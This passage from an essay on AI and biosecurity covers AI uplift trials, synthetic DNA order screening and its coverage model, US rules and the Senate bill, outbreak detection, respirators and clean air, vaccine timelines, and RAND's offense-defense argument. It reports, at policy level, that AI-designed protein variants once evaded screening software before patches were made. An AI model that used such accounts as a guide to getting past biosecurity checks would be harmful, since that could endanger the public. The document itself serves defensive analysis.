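Laboratory skill will most likely remain a serious barrier for complete beginners for some time, but protect less well against people with some training. They already have part of the skill, and better advice could help them avoid some of the mistakes that stopped the novices.

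### Rare attacks and severe ones

AI has clearly increased what people can do in biology at a computer. In laboratory trials, novices got at most a modest benefit from models that are now old, and the benefit to trained scientists in the laboratory is unknown. It is reasonable to believe that AI has made a biological attack somewhat easier, but nobody has shown that it has made a successful one likely.

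The rarity of biological attacks is weak evidence that the danger is small. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% a year and AI doubles it to 0.2%. The chance of no such attack in ten years falls only from 99% to 98%, so we would learn almost nothing from a decade without one about whether the risk had doubled. If such an attack would kill ten million people, the doubling would add an average of 10,000 deaths a year. Cyber attacks happen often enough for people to notice a rise within months, but a similar rise in biological risk could go unnoticed until an attack succeeded.

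Forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The 2025 trial found nothing close to a fivefold uplift. But forecasters had also expected 27% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share, so their estimates of outbreak risk also deserve some caution. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat. New trials with current AI agents, especially trials with trained scientists, would give much better evidence of whether it already has.

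## Whether biological defence can keep pace

Nobody has measured how much current AI helps a trained biologist, so governments have to plan biological defences without knowing how fast the threat is growing. Makers of synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order before anyone builds a pathogen. After a release, somebody has to notice the disease. Masks and clean air can slow its spread, but new vaccines are usually the last defence to arrive.

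Timing matters because epidemics can grow quickly. Suppose 100 people have caught a new disease when the authorities recognise it, and the number doubles every five days. After 100 days, about 100 million people would have caught it. If precautions stretched the doubling time to 20 days, the number would be only 3,200. A vaccine that arrives on day 100 would do far more good in the second case.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

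Companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends, and typically deliver a gene in about a week. Before shipping it, a company can check the sequence for signs of danger and find out who the customer is. Software checks the sequence very quickly, but checking the customer has usually required a person. Getting enough companies to do both checks takes the longest.

Some suppliers have screened voluntarily for more than a decade. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, counts roughly 200 makers of gene-length DNA, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses a count of more than 700 suppliers, which probably includes makers of shorter pieces, and reports that only a small fraction have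 screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it, which IFP would prefer, because a list of companies that screen also shows criminals which ones don't.

The United States has 55% of the world market, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). But market share is a poor measure of protection, because someone trying to avoid screening needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

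IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030. Its model suggests that going from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, and that the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60%. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a malicious buyer can't tell which suppliers screen, and screening catches 90% of dangerous orders. After each refusal, the police either stop the buyer or the buyer tries another supplier. If *c* is the share of suppliers that screen and *d* is the chance that the police stop a refused buyer, then:

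chance of getting the order = (1 − 0.9*c*) ÷ (1 − 0.9*c*(1 − *d*))

| Suppliers that screen | Buyer succeeds if police stop half of refused buyers | Buyer succeeds if police stop a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% |

Screening without reporting is therefore weak even when nearly everyone does it. These figures leave out deterrence, which IFP's model includes. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden car tracker that it credits with a sharp fall in car theft even though under 2% of cars had one. The comparison is a little generous to screening, because a professional thief who steals many cars will probably take one with a tracker eventually, while a biological attacker may need to succeed only once.

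### American rules and the Senate bill

On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal research money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers only had to state that they screened. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

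The US policy on synthetic DNA doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays other criticisms from a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST can count on the money to do so much work so quickly. Both still think screening is worthwhile.

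The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would close the largest gap by directing the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, whoever is paying. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 29 January 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*).

Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants the sponsors to merge it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. NTI would then give the Commerce Department up to a year to write the rules, so private buyers in the United States are unlikely to face binding rules much before 2028.

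Other countries are at a similar stage or further behind. RAND notes that no law requires screening across the European Economic Area, although the EU is considering one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may still lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening, to keep their access to the American market. IFP knows of at least one German supplier that has already done something similar because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

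### AI-designed proteins and the repaired gap

Screening software also has to recognise dangerous sequences that nobody has seen before. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this with AI protein design tools in a *Science* study, which they summarise in *The Paraphrase Project* (2025). They found that the software could not reliably detect AI-designed variants of some dangerous proteins. They then worked with four DNA synthesis companies on patches that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work.

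The gap may have been less dangerous than it sounds. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University says the study did not consider whether anyone could make the proteins, which would take expertise, equipment and money. IFP reports that when researchers redesigned a few harmless proteins in a similar way, the new versions did not reliably keep their function.

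Retellings have already started to make the study sound more alarming. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the study as evidence that screening is increasingly insufficient. The commission writes that each redesigned protein kept its function, which is more than the study showed, and does not mention the patches.

Still, the repair may not last. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) think that many screening systems may need further patches to cope with AI agents, and that screening only gene-length DNA is no longer enough. They work for Sentinel Bio, which has promoted screening for years, so it is significant that they accept they might one day have to give it a lower priority. For now, they remain optimistic about screening.

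AI also makes screening cheaper. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the saving could matter to a small supplier. But suppliers still have little reason to screen, because there are no known cases of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA and the benefit of screening goes mostly to other people.

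### Noticing an outbreak

If prevention fails, the next delay is in detecting the outbreak. The first known Covid-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019, and the World Health Organization learned of the cluster on 31 December. That was fairly quick for a new disease whose symptoms resemble those of many others. HIV, which takes years to make people seriously ill, spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981.

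In the earlier example of an outbreak that doubles every five days, detecting it 20 days sooner would mean a sixteenth as many infections when it is detected. Much of this detection still depends on doctors noticing unusual patients. Wastewater monitoring can find a disease before many people reach hospital, but most programmes look for particular known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find pathogens nobody was looking for, but it costs more and few places use it routinely.

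The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses Covid-19 as a stress test to identify failures in existing monitoring, and argues for systems that run continuously instead of starting up in a crisis.

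AI should help most with analysis. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects it to flag unusual patterns across human, animal and plant health data, which are now scattered over many systems. If AI cut the analysis of a sample from a week to a day, the outbreak in the example would be less than half as large when the authorities learned of it. But someone would still have to collect the sample. AI also has to keep false alarms rare. If 1,000 sites each test daily, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 produces one false alarm a day on average, and officials may start to ignore the alarms.

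### Masks and clean indoor air

A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters the air its wearer breathes. The American N95 standard requires the filter material to stop at least 95% of test particles. A respirator works the same way against a familiar virus and one that nobody has identified, so people can use it as soon as they suspect an outbreak.

People can protect themselves with a respirator only if they have one. Early in 2020 the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion. Factories took many months to catch up. Reusable respirators would make a stockpile more practical, since one mask with spare filters can last for months. If each mask and its filters cost $40, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $2 billion.

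Buildings can protect people who aren't wearing masks. Ventilation and filters remove infectious particles from the air, and ultraviolet lamps can inactivate them. In a room with well-mixed air, the level of particles settles at roughly the rate people breathe them out divided by the rate the system removes them. Tripling the removal rate therefore cuts exposure by about two-thirds, though it helps less when people talk face to face.

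The effects of these measures also multiply. If each patient infects three others, an outbreak keeps growing until precautions prevent more than two-thirds of infections. If masks prevent half of them and air cleaning prevents 40% of the rest, each patient infects an average of 3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, others, and the outbreak shrinks. These figures are optimistic because few people wear masks at home, where diseases often spread.

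Most buildings are a long way from having clean air. Building rules have mostly treated ventilation as a way to keep people comfortable rather than to prevent infection. The American engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling infectious particles in 2023, but it is mandatory only where an authority adopts it. Millions of building owners would each have to pay for improvements, much as towns once had to pay for their own forts against cannon. AI can do little to speed this up, except perhaps by helping to design better filters and germicidal lamps.

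### Why a vaccine designed in two days took almost a year

Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest in history, and design accounted for almost none of the time.

| Date | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists make the virus's genome public | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and American government scientists settle their vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteer receives it | 65 |
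| 27 July 2020 | Large final-stage trials of the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines begin | 198 |
| 9 November 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works | 303 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December 2020 | Britain begins mass vaccination | 332 |
| Early November 2021 | Half of the world's people have had at least one dose | About 660 |
| Early 2023 | About a quarter of people in low-income countries have had one | About 1,100 |

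Even if AI had designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine instantly, it would have saved two days out of about 660. A better design might have saved more time by making the vaccine easier to produce or keep cold. AI could also help much more with an unfamiliar pathogen. Moderna's design was quick because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses, whereas four decades of work have not produced an HIV vaccine.

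Trials took most of the time before authorisation. Researchers had to watch for side effects and wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease to show whether the vaccine prevented it. AI can help plan a trial and analyse its results, but it can't make a person's immune system respond faster.

Production and delivery then determined how quickly people could be vaccinated. Pfizer had hoped to make 100 million doses in 2020 but halved its target, which left enough for 25 million people at two doses each. Somebody also had to give each dose in person to someone willing to take it, whereas a software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight. Teran warns that biological vulnerabilities are "drastically harder to patch" than those in software.

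The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. If the count for Covid-19 had started when the virus's genome was published, the deadline would have been 20 April 2020, 226 days before Britain authorised a vaccine. Meeting it would probably have saved a great many lives. But the mission would not necessarily have sped up the rollout, and if that had taken as long as it really did, half the world would not have had a dose until late March 2021.

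Treatments can arrive sooner if they are drugs doctors already have. In June 2020 a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and British hospitals immediately started giving it to them. A new drug, like a vaccine, needs trials and factories. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target. Some treatments work by attaching to a virus, so AI may soon produce many more candidates, though doctors would still have to find out which ones help patients.

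### RAND's case that biology favours attack

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, by Casey Aveggio and colleagues (RAND, August 2025), identifies five broad differences between the attacker's position and the defender's and judges which side each one favours. According to the summary in Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), four of the five favour the attacker, so biology as a whole favours the attacker too.

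A biological attacker has the advantage of speed, because a pathogen multiplies while people are still developing a vaccine. Attacking is also cheaper, since making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while producing billions of vaccine doses costs billions. The attacker can choose any of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while the defender has to prepare for them all. The attacker can also fail repeatedly and try again. Defenders have better access to money, equipment and knowledge, but Aveggio and colleagues think this advantage may shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

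As with Lohn's list for cyber conflict, counting the advantages doesn't show how large each one is, and some look weaker on inspection. An attacker who fails may go to prison, and defenders can survive a failure if they contain the outbreak. SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2002–03, and health workers stopped it without a vaccine, using isolation, contact tracing and protective equipment. They were fortunate that people with SARS mostly infected others after becoming visibly ill.

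The attacker's advantages in speed, cost and choice are also largest when defenders need a separate vaccine for each disease. A respirator already in a cupboard can be used immediately, and it works about as well whichever airborne pathogen the attacker chose. Filters and metagenomic sequencing have the same strengths. Turner's summary includes air disinfection among the ways to shift the balance back towards defence, so this argument partly extends RAND's rather than rejecting it.

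Broad defences have limits. Respirators and filters do little against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects, and people tire of wearing masks. But a pandemic would most likely have to spread between people, and airborne spread is among the hardest kinds to stop by other means. Biology probably favours the attacker today, because few places have these defences on the scale required. A country that had them could be much better protected, even against a pathogen that AI had helped to design.

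*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* objects that accelerating defensive technology has its own risks, and that people worried about catastrophe neglect political institutions, alliances and the investigation of threats. These objections have some merit. A government whose population was well protected might be less afraid to use a biological weapon, which is the security dilemma again. But that worry applies mainly to states, and it seems a poor reason to leave nurses without respirators. Investigation also complements screening, which works badly if nobody follows up refused orders.

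### Which defences could be ready first

Respirators are probably the quickest defence to put in place. The technology is old, and a government could buy enough for its essential workers within a year or two. It would also have to replace ageing stock and plan how to distribute the masks within days, and governments tend to neglect both tasks between pandemics.

Screening could cover most American purchases by about 2028 if Congress acts, but worldwide coverage by 2030 looks ambitious. IFP counts fewer than 50 people working full-time on DNA synthesis security, and Monrad and colleagues know of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop machines. Even good screening would mainly give the other defences more time.

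A useful detection network might take several years to build. It could start at major airports and in large cities' sewers, where a modest number of sites would cover many travellers and residents. Equipping most buildings to clean their air would take decades at the usual pace of renovation, although hospitals, care homes and schools could come first.

Nobody can stockpile a vaccine against an unknown disease, but much of the work can be done in advance. Scientists can develop and test prototypes for the main families of viruses, and governments can pay factories to stay ready. However, the United States has recently cut funding for research on mRNA, the technology behind the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) recommends that Congress restore the funding and that the Pentagon make mRNA manufacturing for biodefence a priority. Its author co-founded an mRNA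 advocacy group, but the case for having factories ready before an outbreak doesn't depend on which technology they use.

The most prominent recent American plan is an update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's 2021 plan for preventing pandemics. The update, published in July 2026, adds AI as the program's sixteenth technology priority. It calls for investment in AI-assisted surveillance, diagnosis and drug discovery, adaptive DNA screening, tests of AI models before release, and tools for tracing a pathogen to its source. These priorities are sensible, but the update sets no budget or deadline for them. It also devotes much more space to analysis and design, which AI is already making faster, than to the production and delivery that held up the Covid-19 vaccines.
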